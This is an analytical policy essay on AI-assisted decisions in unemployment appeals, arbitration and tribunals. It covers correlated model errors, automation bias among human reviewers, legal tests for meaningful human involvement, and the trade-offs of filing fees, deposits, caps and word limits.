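Nevada's employment agency uses AI to recommend decisions on unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the agency had wanted its Google-run tool since summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it. Claimants still get a hearing, after which the tool reads the transcript, applies state law and drafts a ruling, which two state workers check and a referee signs. According to Ground News' summary of the article, the contract required a 90% success rate, and a decision should take five minutes instead of up to several hours. The Nevada Independent's opinion column *Wrong answers, faster* objects that claimants can't opt out and might not know that AI wrote the ruling.

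A tool that just met a 90% target would write 1,000 wrong drafts in 10,000 appeals. If the two workers reviewing the drafts each missed 20% of the wrong ones, and their misses were unrelated, 40 would reach the referee. If the second worker checked less carefully because a colleague had already approved the draft, up to 200 would. If the agency defines success as matching referees' past rulings, drafts that repeat the referees' mistakes would also count as successes.

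The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. It was trained on past awards and examples labelled by experts, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs each decision. According to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, the association expects time savings starting at 20–25% and cost savings starting at around 35%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the tool had not issued an award as of March 2026, so those savings were still forecasts.

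Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. This check could prevent some appeals, but it doesn't show how well AI would decide appeals.

An agency can't yet choose a tool from published test results. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on tests of AI agents and found no test that met all their criteria. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks, linked as they are in a real process, and results that covered cost and fairness as well as accuracy. Landau and colleagues recommend pilots on real cases, which should leave nobody worse off than under the old system, and a way to abandon the tool if people can't contest its decisions. An agency could run the AI alongside its human reviewers for several months without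 showing them its results, then have experts examine the cases where they disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A sample of agreements is necessary because two systems can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose software gets 10% of decisions wrong and a reviewer examines all of them. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's and she misses 20% of the errors, 2% of decisions stay wrong. Now suppose an AI reviewer shares the software's blind spot on 70% of the errors, so it never catches those, and misses 20% of the rest. If e is the original error rate, s the share of errors in the blind spot and m the share of other errors the reviewer misses, then

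decisions still wrong = e × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 0.10 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 7.6%.

In that case, the review has removed less than a quarter of the errors. An agency might not notice, because the reviewer would seldom disagree with the software, and managers could take their agreement as evidence that both were accurate.

The 70% is only an illustration, but researchers have found strong overlap between different models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average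 correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, and gives 0.1–0.3 as the typical range among people.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, but a good applicant whom one model ranked too low couldn't count on a higher ranking from another.

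Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, judged against the majority view of 100 people. Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

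An agency might hope to avoid shared mistakes by buying its reviewing model from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state to tell whether it treated a statement as true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two systems accepts a false statement, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

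p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

Suppose the first system wrongly refuses 10% of qualified claimants, and the reviewing model would wrongly refuse 20%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both refuse 6.3% of qualified claimants. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 5.1%. Halving the reviewing model's error rate would help more, reducing it to 4.2% even at the higher correlation. So the agency should choose an accurate reviewing model over one that merely differs from the first, and seek independent evidence. A second model reading the same incomplete file can easily repeat the error, but a call to the surgeon may supply the missing information.

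Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An agency could ask each model whether the claimant can stand for six hours, and separately whether she can't. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. But the check misses models that are consistently wrong, so passing it doesn't prove that the models are accurate.

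### What people do with wrong advice

A human reviewer may catch errors that two AI systems share, provided she doesn't simply adopt the AI's answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested diagnoses that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 80% and 20% right. Benefit officials do different work, but a new official with a long queue has at least as much reason as an inexperienced radiologist to trust the software.

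Making a judgment before seeing AI advice helps people resist advice that is wrong. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people least liked the ones that worked best. Managers who choose a tool by how much staff like it may therefore choose one that encourages deference to the AI.

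Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people with more time per case were less likely to follow a wrong AI prediction. A backlog leaves staff less time per case, so an agency may start relying on AI drafts when its staff are least able to correct them.

The problem may be advice in general rather than AI. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. A confident memo from the official who made the first decision could therefore sway a reviewer just as much. An agency should consider holding back the memo too until the reviewer has formed a view.

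### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. It sets no minimum time per complaint and doesn't clearly require a person to read every one. A large platform could afford to have staff spend a minute on each. At that pace, TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 would take about 257,000 hours, which is the work of roughly 285 full-time staff over those six months. Five minutes each would take more than 1,400 staff. A minute may be enough for an obvious joke but not for a suspended account with years of posts.

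The right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR would mean little if only another piece of software reviewed the software's decision. Adding an official at the end of the process does not always take an organisation outside the article's scope. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI recommendation that reviewers almost always follow, although the court was not considering appeals.

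The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would include most disability appeals. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and a person's signature alone is unlikely to count as meaningful.

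European data protection regulators say that for human review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In an appeal, she must be able to open the original evidence as well as the AI's summary, and have enough time to read it. She also shouldn't need a manager's permission to disagree with the AI. An agency can test whether she is checking the AI's recommendations by occasionally giving her one it knows is wrong, as long as it corrects any mistake she misses before anyone acts on it.

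Courts have begun to set stricter limits on how judges and arbitrators use AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award in which AI had invented every legal citation. The court found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026), but it did not ban arbitrators from using AI.

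Quebec's courts have since adopted guidelines for their own judges, summarised in Kyla Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026). Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons. A Quebec judge could therefore not use a tool like Nevada's. England's judges have set themselves looser limits. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", which could allow a good deal of drafting.

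### Dividing the work

To compare designs, take the earlier agency with 10,000 appealed refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. As before, a person working alone misses 20% of the errors, and an AI reviewer with the shared blind spot misses 76%. Assume that a different model shares the blind spot on only half of the errors, that a person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, and that people always accept the AI's advice when it correctly identifies an error. If they see the advice before deciding, they follow it half of the time when it wrongly supports a refusal, and otherwise judge the case as well as they would alone.

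| Design | Wrong refusals left | Files a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 760 | 0 |
| AI decides, but a person hears a random tenth | 704 | 1,000 |
| A different model decides everything | 600 | 0 |
| A person decides after seeing the AI's view | 456 | 10,000 |
| A person decides alone | 200 | 10,000 |
| A person decides first, then reconsiders a refusal if the AI would grant the appeal | 152 | 10,000, some twice |
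| AI may grant but not refuse, and a person decides the rest | 152 | about 9,600 |

When a person sees the AI's view before deciding, more than twice as many errors remain as when a person works alone. Having people hear a random tenth of appeals corrects few errors by itself, but it lets the agency measure how many the AI makes. Having a person decide before seeing the AI's view works well but saves no labour, so it suits decisions where a mistake could do lasting harm, such as asylum or a patient's discharge from care.

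A rule that AI may grant appeals but not refuse them does equally well, because a person still reads any appeal the AI doesn't grant, so the AI can't make a wronged claimant's position worse. California has had a similar rule for health insurers' first decisions since January 2025. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse care on grounds of medical necessity.

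The table leaves out mistaken grants. If the AI grants 2% of the 9,000 appeals from people who don't qualify, it makes 180 mistakes, which cost $90,000 at $500 each. The AI also saves little work in this example, because most of the appeals are weak and still go to a person. The rule is more useful where most appeals succeed. If 80% are valid, as the Medicare Advantage figures suggest, and the AI recognises three-quarters of the valid ones, it clears 60% of the queue.

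The design is vulnerable to appellants who learn what the AI grants. They risk very little by trying to fool it, since a failed attempt sends the appeal to a person. If appellants shared the phrases and documents that work, and the AI started granting 40% of the invalid appeals, it would make 3,600 mistaken grants, at a cost of $1.8 million. The average value of an invalid appeal at the AI stage would rise from $10 to $200, which would attract more of them. The agency would probably notice, because the share of all appeals that the AI grants would jump from about 4% to 38%. But it could easily miss a small group that filed 50 false appeals a month.

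The safest basis for an automatic grant is a fact the appellant can't create by writing, such as a mistake in the agency's own records or a hospital's direct confirmation of a diagnosis. Knowing this rule doesn't help an appellant unless the fact is true. The agency can also cap the value of automatic grants and have a person check a random sample of them.

A less obvious danger is that appeals the AI doesn't grant will in effect be refused. If the AI grants most of the good appeals, a reviewer will learn that the files she gets are mostly weak, and may read them less carefully. Sending her some files that the AI would have granted, without saying which, would give her a reason to keep reading carefully, though those claimants would wait longer.

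AI could also give the reviewer a better draft ruling to work from. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose treating a challenge as an exchange of arguments in which each side can dispute the other's premises, and the decision stands only if the organisation can answer the last objection. If a draft ruling listed the claimant's objections this way, with the evidence for each answer, the reviewer could see any objection the AI had failed to address, though she would still have to check the answers it gave.

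### When the alternative is a wait of months

The strongest case for AI review is that many people don't currently get a timely review, and even a correct ruling can come too late to help them pay the rent. In mid-2024, four years after the pandemic overwhelmed its unemployment system, Nevada still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

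If AI doesn't help decide appeals, hurried humans may decide them instead. The hurried reviewers in the earlier example caught only 20% of wrong refusals, slightly fewer than the 24% that even the AI with the shared blind spot catches. An agency could also respond to a flood of appeals by charging fees, which Schmitz and colleagues say is faster than adding capacity but often makes access less equal. They recommend that governments clarify in advance which responses are legal. If an agency waits until it has a backlog, a fee may be the only measure it can introduce quickly.

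Because the AI is fast, it could start payments while claimants wait for a person to review their appeals. Suppose the benefit is worth $500 a month and the wait is eight months. The AI immediately finds 240 of the 1,000 wrongly refused claimants, and those 240 receive $960,000 in total during the wait. The 180 people it wrongly grants receive $720,000, some of which the agency may never recover. If appellants learned to fool the AI and mistaken grants doubled, more of the money would go to people who don't qualify than to people who do. A much larger share would go to people who qualify in a channel where most appeals are valid.

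Letting the AI refuse appeals quickly is riskier, even if claimants can then ask for a person, because some give up at each additional step. If 30% of the 760 people whose valid appeals the AI missed gave up instead of asking, 228 would lose without anyone having read their file. Any appeal the AI doesn't grant should therefore go to a person automatically.

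## Which limits on filing stop floods without shutting out valid appeals?

An agency that can't review appeals any faster can try to receive fewer of them. Officials are tempted by filing limits because they are quick to introduce. An agency that already takes online payments can add a fee in weeks, whereas hiring reviewers or rebuilding a computer system can take years. But many limits keep people out for reasons that have little to do with whether the agency wronged them.

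### What governments have tried

Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56% of their 84 cases of apparent flooding, though the response was often just guidance on using AI. They counted added friction in 14 cases, a redesigned service in 13 and new AI tools in 21. The redesigns were all small, such as South Korea's service for checking case numbers. Most of the AI tools handled a single step, such as analysing the sentiment of comments on British local plans. The team did not measure whether any of these responses worked.

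Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation on energy policy by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Blocking an address takes minutes and stops a crude script, but a campaign can get around the block by using rented connections. A block can also shut out valid appeals, because hundreds of people using a library or a mobile network may share one address. A blocked appellant might miss her deadline and lose her case, whereas losing a comment on energy policy does limited harm because somebody else has probably made the same point.

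In the Netherlands, firms contest property-tax valuations at no charge to the homeowner and earn their money from the costs that municipalities pay when an objection succeeds. According to Schmitz and colleagues, a narrow reform stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain types of objection. This made bulk filing less profitable without charging homeowners, although some homeowners would never have objected without a firm to do it for them. AI weakens this remedy because homeowners can use a chatbot instead of a firm.

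Australia's government proposed fees for freedom of information requests, partly because of AI-written ones. The bill would also have allowed fees for appeals against refusals. Lawyers objected that hostile foreign governments and big companies could easily pay about A$50, while a small news outlet making hundreds of requests could not, according to *Key issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the bill (Parliament of Australia). Johnson (2025) reported in *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request* that officials admitted they couldn't tell whether any requests came from AI bots.

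Schmitz and colleagues mention the Australian fees among responses that appear effective, but the fees never took effect. The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, and the Senate removed it from its agenda on 5 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) page. SBS reported that the government lacked the votes. The minister said the bill would return in revised form, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*.

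### Four years of employment tribunal fees

The best evidence on whether a fee keeps out weak cases comes from Britain and predates chatbots. Until July 2013, workers could bring a claim to an employment tribunal for free. The government then began charging £390 for simpler claims, such as those for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for others, such as those for unfair dismissal and discrimination. It mainly wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs, but it also hoped to encourage settlements and deter weak claims. These fees applied to new claims against employers, but the government also introduced a £1,600 fee for appealing a tribunal's decision.

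The fees ended in July 2017 with the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a case brought by a trade union. According to the judgment, claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down, while the Ministry of Justice thought that an improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%. Officials' more pessimistic forecast had assumed a 5% drop for every £100 of fee, or about 20% for a £390 claim and 60% for a £1,200 one, but the cheaper type of claim fell by more than the expensive type.

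After the fees came in, the share of claims that succeeded was consistently lower, and the share that failed was higher. If the fees had deterred mostly weak claims, the success rate should have risen. The Lord Chancellor, the minister defending the fees, accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. The fees may not explain the whole decline in the success rate, because from 2014 workers had to contact the conciliation service Acas before claiming, and some strong claims may have settled there.

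Shavell's simplest model predicts better sorting because everyone in it stands to gain the same amount, but real claims vary widely in value. In 2013 the median award for unlawful deductions from wages was £900, and a quarter of awards were below £500. A government study from that year found that even after enforcement action, only 49% of successful claimants had been paid in full and 35% had received nothing.

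Suppose a worker has an 80% chance of winning £500, and half of all winners actually get their money. A tribunal would normally order the employer to refund her £390 fee if she won, so she can expect

0.8 × 0.5 × (£500 + £390) = £356,

which is less than the fee. A colleague with a weak discrimination claim has a 20% chance of winning £14,000. He can expect 0.2 × 0.5 × (£14,000 + £1,200) = £1,520, which is more than his £1,200 fee. The fee therefore keeps out the strong claim and lets in the weak one.

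Actual awards changed as this example suggests. Between 2012–13 and 2015–16, the share of successful race discrimination claims that won less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. The fees seem to have screened out claims for small sums much more than claims with little merit.

Fee waivers did not solve the problem. The government had expected about 77% of claimants to get a full or partial waiver, but only about 29% were getting one by 2016. Anyone whose household had £3,000 in savings had to pay in full, and a redundancy payment could put a newly dismissed worker over that limit. The fees also did not clearly encourage settlement, since some employers reportedly waited to negotiate until they saw whether the worker would pay.

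The Supreme Court held that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice, and that people must be able to afford a fee in practice. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

A fee is one of the few obstacles to filing that AI doesn't make easier to overcome, because someone using a chatbot still has to pay the full £390. But a well-funded campaign can pay it, and a person who has paid can still file thousands of pages. Offering waivers would also create more applications that AI could fill in and the agency would have to process. The British case doesn't show whether a very small fee could stop automated filing without deterring many people, as several contributors to the Australian inquiry hoped.

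### Deposits that winners get back

A deposit refunded only to winners comes closer to charging by merit. In the earlier benefit example, winning is worth $500, filing costs $5, and the chance of success is 80% for a wrongly refused claimant and 5% for a rightly refused one. A $100 deposit would cost the wrongly refused claimant $20 on average, so she would still expect to gain $375 by appealing. It would cost the rightly refused claimant $95 on average, so he would expect to lose $75. Even a deposit of about $22 would deter him.

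The scheme depends on careful reviewers. If hurried reviewers catch only 20% of wrong refusals, the wronged claimant loses her deposit four times out of five and her expected gain falls to $15. She also has to find $100 just after losing her income. An agency could spare her that by taking no deposit and charging only people whose appeals a reviewer finds hopeless, but it would then have to collect from people who may have nothing.

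In British employment tribunals, a judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can order the claimant to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with it, after asking what the claimant can afford. The claimant gets the money back unless she loses for substantially the reasons the judge gave. The Law Gazette reported a case in which a claimant had apparently used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions but could not justify her claim when the judge questioned her. The judge ordered a deposit, plus £1,000 towards the employer's costs. Selective deposits spare people with strong cases, but a judge has to study the claim before ordering one, so they save time only at later stages.

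### One person, one appeal

A cap on filings per person is less effective against floods of appeals than against floods of information requests. Each appeal challenges a particular decision, so an agency can use the reference number on its refusal letter to allow only one open appeal per refusal. If the agency has refused 10,000 people once each, a cap of one appeal per person still allows 10,000 appeals.

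Caps are more useful when one person can create many disputes, such as a scammer with thousands of platform accounts or a campaigner who sends hundreds of information requests. In 2023–24, Australia's online safety regulator received 2,288% more information requests than in the previous year, many of them from a campaign meant to divert its staff from other work. The cap should apply to each appellant rather than each sender, because a limit per sender would shut out legal aid offices and groups like digiQ, whose bulk disputes over hate speech mostly succeeded.

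An agency can enforce a cap only if it can tell when two filings come from the same person. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, because it lets software apply the limit and fill in details the government already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity. It doesn't stop long or complicated filings, though. South Korea has a mandatory system, and its electronic courts still appear among the flooding cases because filings became more complex. People without a phone, current papers or a fixed address need another way to file, such as a staffed counter.

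Requiring names can exclude people who have good reason to hide them. Australia's bill would have banned anonymous information requests. Agencies wanted the ban partly because they can't have someone declared a vexatious applicant without proving that a series of abusive requests came from one person. Journalists and human rights groups replied that whistleblowers would stop asking. Before dropping the bill, the government partly gave way by agreeing to let an intermediary file for an unnamed person, as long as the request didn't seek that person's own personal or business information.

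A *personhood credential* could give each side most of what it wanted. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. An issuer, perhaps a passport office, checks once that a person is real and doesn't already have a credential, and her phone then stores a secret key. When she files a request, the phone combines the key with the agency's name to produce a code. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the code came from a valid credential without revealing whose. The agency gets the same code each time she files, so it can count her requests or bar her. Another agency gets a different code, so the two agencies can't track her by comparing records.

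The proof shows that someone used a real person's credential, but the user may not be the owner. In the benefit example, a hopeless appeal earns an average profit of $20 when filing costs $5. If appeals on a platform were similarly profitable and each credential allowed three, a campaign could pay an owner up to $60 to rent hers, but only up to $20 if each credential allowed one. Such a trade has already existed for World ID, a scheme that scans people's irises to confirm that each person is unique. In 2023, news reports described buyers in China paying about $30 for accounts that people in poorer countries had verified.

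Stolen credentials harm honest appellants more than rented ones do. A thief can use up the victim's one appeal, and the system will then reject her as a repeat filer when she tries to contest a real decision. A new face scan at each filing would make theft harder, but it wouldn't prevent renting, because the owner can take the scan herself, and some honest people would fail it. Any cap therefore needs a person who can cancel a stolen credential and restore the victim's right to appeal. Renting is less of a threat to benefit appeals, where the agency already knows the claimant and can pay only into her own account.

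### A 300-page argument

Most of these limits don't restrict length. In September 2026, the Employment Appeal Tribunal issued a warning after a claimant submitted a skeleton argument of 300 pages and 132,000 words. A skeleton argument is supposed to be a short outline. He had used ChatGPT to write it for an appeal against the striking out of a claim, according to Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* page, which lists the case as *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours. The reviewer in the earlier example, who spends 24 minutes on each file, could finish 22 appeals in that time.

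People with good cases also send too much. One employment claimant who had won £53,782 sent the tribunal four documents, totalling 47 pages, asking it to reconsider the award. The Law Gazette reported that the judge thought AI had written them and found them highly repetitive. The judge said a single document in the claimant's own words would be easier to understand.

A word limit directly addresses long filings, and AI makes it easier to meet. A chatbot can cut 40 pages to four in seconds, although the appellant has to check that it kept the point that matters. The limit is harder on someone who writes without help, so if her appeal is too long, a reviewer should ask for a shorter version or accept the long one rather than reject it outright. The limit should cover the whole appeal, because appellants may otherwise move arguments into appendices or file several applications.

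The limit should apply to argument, not to evidence. A patient may need to submit 400 pages of hospital records, and she can help the reviewer by listing the five pages that matter. The agency's argument needs a limit too, or a claimant could have only four pages to answer 200 pages of argument.

Australia's bill would have limited processing time rather than word count, by letting agencies refuse information requests that needed more than 40 hours to process. Some requests had taken over 200 hours. An investigative researcher told the committee that many of her investigations would have exceeded the cap, including one into incidents in immigration detention. The Law Council of Australia pointed out that whether a request exceeded the cap would also depend on how well the agency managed its records. The cap would therefore reward bad record-keeping, because an agency with disorganized files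 could refuse a request that a well-organized one would have to answer.

Structured forms also limit the length of appeals, but they need the open section described earlier for facts the form leaves out. They don't reduce the number of appeals, since AI can fill in boxes as easily as it writes letters. A form may even increase the number by making the process clearer, which is welcome if the additional appeals are valid.

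Requiring appellants to disclose their use of AI would do less to stop floods, because only honest people would comply and an agency that can't identify AI text couldn't check. After automated requests inundated election workers, Washington State went further and let agencies refuse information requests they believe a bot generated. If a tribunal applied such a rule to appeals, it could turn away a disabled claimant whose AI assistant had filed for her. A tribunal learns more by asking who can vouch for each fact than by asking whether the appellant used AI.

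### Deciding similar appeals together

If software misreads one type of hospital form, 500 people may appeal over the same mistake. Reviewing each appeal separately, at 24 minutes each, would take 200 hours. The reviewer could instead spend ten hours deciding the common question in a few lead cases while the others wait, then six minutes on each file to confirm that it involves the same form. That would take 60 hours. Grouping can also lower the fee per person. Under the British fees, 250 workers who brought the same discrimination claim together would have paid £7,200 in total, or about £29 each, instead of £1,200 each.

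The reviewer should group appeals by what the decision-maker did, not by their wording. People who use the same chatbot may send nearly identical letters about different facts, and an organised campaign can use AI to reword one complaint in a thousand ways. The agency's records are a better guide because they show which appeals involve the same rule, software version or data field.

Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches. That can be reasonable for comments on a plan, where a thousand copies of an argument add little to the first, but it would be wrong for appeals. Each appellant is entitled to a decision on her own case, even if her letter matches everyone else's. If appeals are grouped, anyone whose facts differ must be able to leave the group.

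A decision-maker can also exploit the grouping of appeals. If an insurer expects to lose a lead case, it can pay that patient in full, ending her appeal and avoiding a ruling that would help the other 499. The reviewer should therefore pick several lead cases and answer the common question even if some settle.

### Penalties and refusals

Tribunals can try to discourage weak filings by explaining what the law requires. In British employment tribunals, applications for *interim relief*, an order that can keep a dismissed worker's wages coming until the full hearing, used to number about 20 a year. They have since risen more than 100-fold, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Dino reports that new guidance in June 2026 stressed how strong a case must be to get such an order. Guidance doesn't burden honest applicants, and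 chatbots may relay it to users, but it won't deter someone who has nothing to lose by applying.

Financial penalties can deter abusive filing by putting the filer's money at risk. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr L Thompson v Cepac Limited and Other* (2026), the judge struck out a man's claims for unreasonable and vexatious conduct and ordered him to pay one of his opponents £20,000. But a penalty that large can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. McIlveen advises employers' lawyers to send costs warnings to claimants who behave unreasonably, in *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*. AI makes those warnings easier to write too, and a worker with a good claim and no lawyer may not know that the tribunal is unlikely to order them to pay.

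The Employment Appeal Tribunal can require people who keep bringing meritless cases to get permission before making any new claim. The Attorney General must first show that the person has acted habitually, persistently and without reasonable ground, which was the test in *The Attorney General v Ms Sandra Messi* (2026). In *The Attorney General v Mr Christian Mallon* (2025), the tribunal made the restriction indefinite. Because it takes a long record to trigger the restriction, it is safe for first-time appellants but takes effect late. A determined person could also get around it by having AI file in other people's names.

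Article 12(5) of the GDPR normally requires an organisation to respond free of charge when someone asks for their data or, under Article 22, for a human to review an automated decision. If a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, the organisation may charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it must prove that it is.

In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the matching rule for complaints to data protection authorities. A man in Austria had sent 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show abusive intent. In March 2026, it held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that even a first request for personal data can be excessive. A man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later and claimed at least €1,000 when the company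 refused. The company said that he did this systematically.

The German court had to decide whether he had. To refuse his request, the company must show that he made it to create grounds for compensation, not to find out how it was using his data. Reports that he had made many such requests and compensation claims can count as evidence. *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, concludes that intent matters more than the number of requests.

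These rulings protect someone who has received 20 wrong decisions and needs to contest all 20. They do little to limit a surge of sincere requests, because 10,000 people who each use AI to file one are all within their rights. Proving bad intent may also take longer than answering the request.

The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret "abuse", an insurer might try to use this rule to refuse a patient who wants her file for an appeal.

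### Removing the reason to appeal

Before charging appellants a fee, an agency should try allowing only one open appeal per decision, setting a word limit on arguments and grouping similar cases. These measures place little burden on first-time appellants, but they don't help wronged people who never file.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 wrong refusals in the benefit example come from the misread hospital form. When the first few appellants win, the agency finds every refusal that involved the form and pays all 400 people. The table compares this automatic correction with cheaper filing. As before, reviewers correct 80% of the other wrong refusals they see. In the first two rows, half of the wronged people can't afford to appeal.

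| | Appeals to review | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Filing is expensive | 500 | 400 |
| Filing is expensive, with automatic correction | about 300 | 640 |
| Filing is nearly free | 10,000 | 800 |
| Filing is nearly free, with automatic correction | about 9,600 | 880 |

When filing is expensive, automatic correction helps 240 more people and reduces the reviewers' work. It barely reduces a flood, because 9,000 of the 10,000 appeals come from people the agency refused correctly. To receive fewer of those appeals, the agency has to give reasons that convince people the refusal was right, or help them find out before applying that they don't qualify.

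The agency could prevent some wrong refusals if, before refusing a claim, it sent the claimant the facts it had recorded and asked whether they were right. The warehouse worker would see that her file said she could stand for six hours, and she could correct it without appealing. Some people would give false corrections, so the agency would still have to check important changes with a doctor.

An agency can also remove the need for some requests. In 2024–25, 74% of Australian information requests were for personal information, and the proposed fee would not have applied to people seeking their own. In 2023, another Senate committee recommended that agencies find ways to release such information directly. A benefit agency could enclose the claimant's file with its refusal letter, so that she wouldn't have to appeal just to see what the file contained.

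Automatically correcting other decisions that share an error costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to treat each successful appeal as a one-off. A reviewer who finds an error could therefore order the agency to list every other decision that used the same data field or software version. The agency should correct those decisions automatically only when the change favours the claimant. When Australia's Robodebt scheme reopened old cases in bulk to take money back, its software averaged people's annual income and wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

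## How can anyone tell that an appeal channel has stopped working?

A filing limit or a new AI reviewer can look like a success when it has failed, because most of the figures that managers watch can have a bad explanation as well as a good one. For example, if an agency introduces a fee and appeals fall by two-thirds, the queue gets shorter whether the fee deterred people with hopeless cases or people with no income.

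| What managers see | Good explanation | Bad explanation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal | Most refusals are right | People don't know they can appeal, or have given up | A random audit of refusals that nobody appealed |
| The queue is short | There are enough reviewers | Reviewers skim the files | A blind second review of decided appeals |
| The overturn rate falls | First decisions have improved | Reviewers are tired | A random audit, plus test appeals with known answers |
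| The overturn rate is high | Reviewers are independent | The agency refuses carelessly because few people appeal | A random audit, plus the reason for each reversal |
| Reviewers nearly always agree with the AI | The AI is accurate | Reviewers sign whatever it recommends | Test appeals in which the AI's advice is wrong |
| Few winners complain afterwards | They got their remedy | They have stopped trying | Calls to a sample of winners |

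According to KFF, a high overturn rate could be a bad sign in Medicare Advantage. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to give way to the patients who do appeal, because losing at the automatic outside review hurts a plan's star rating.

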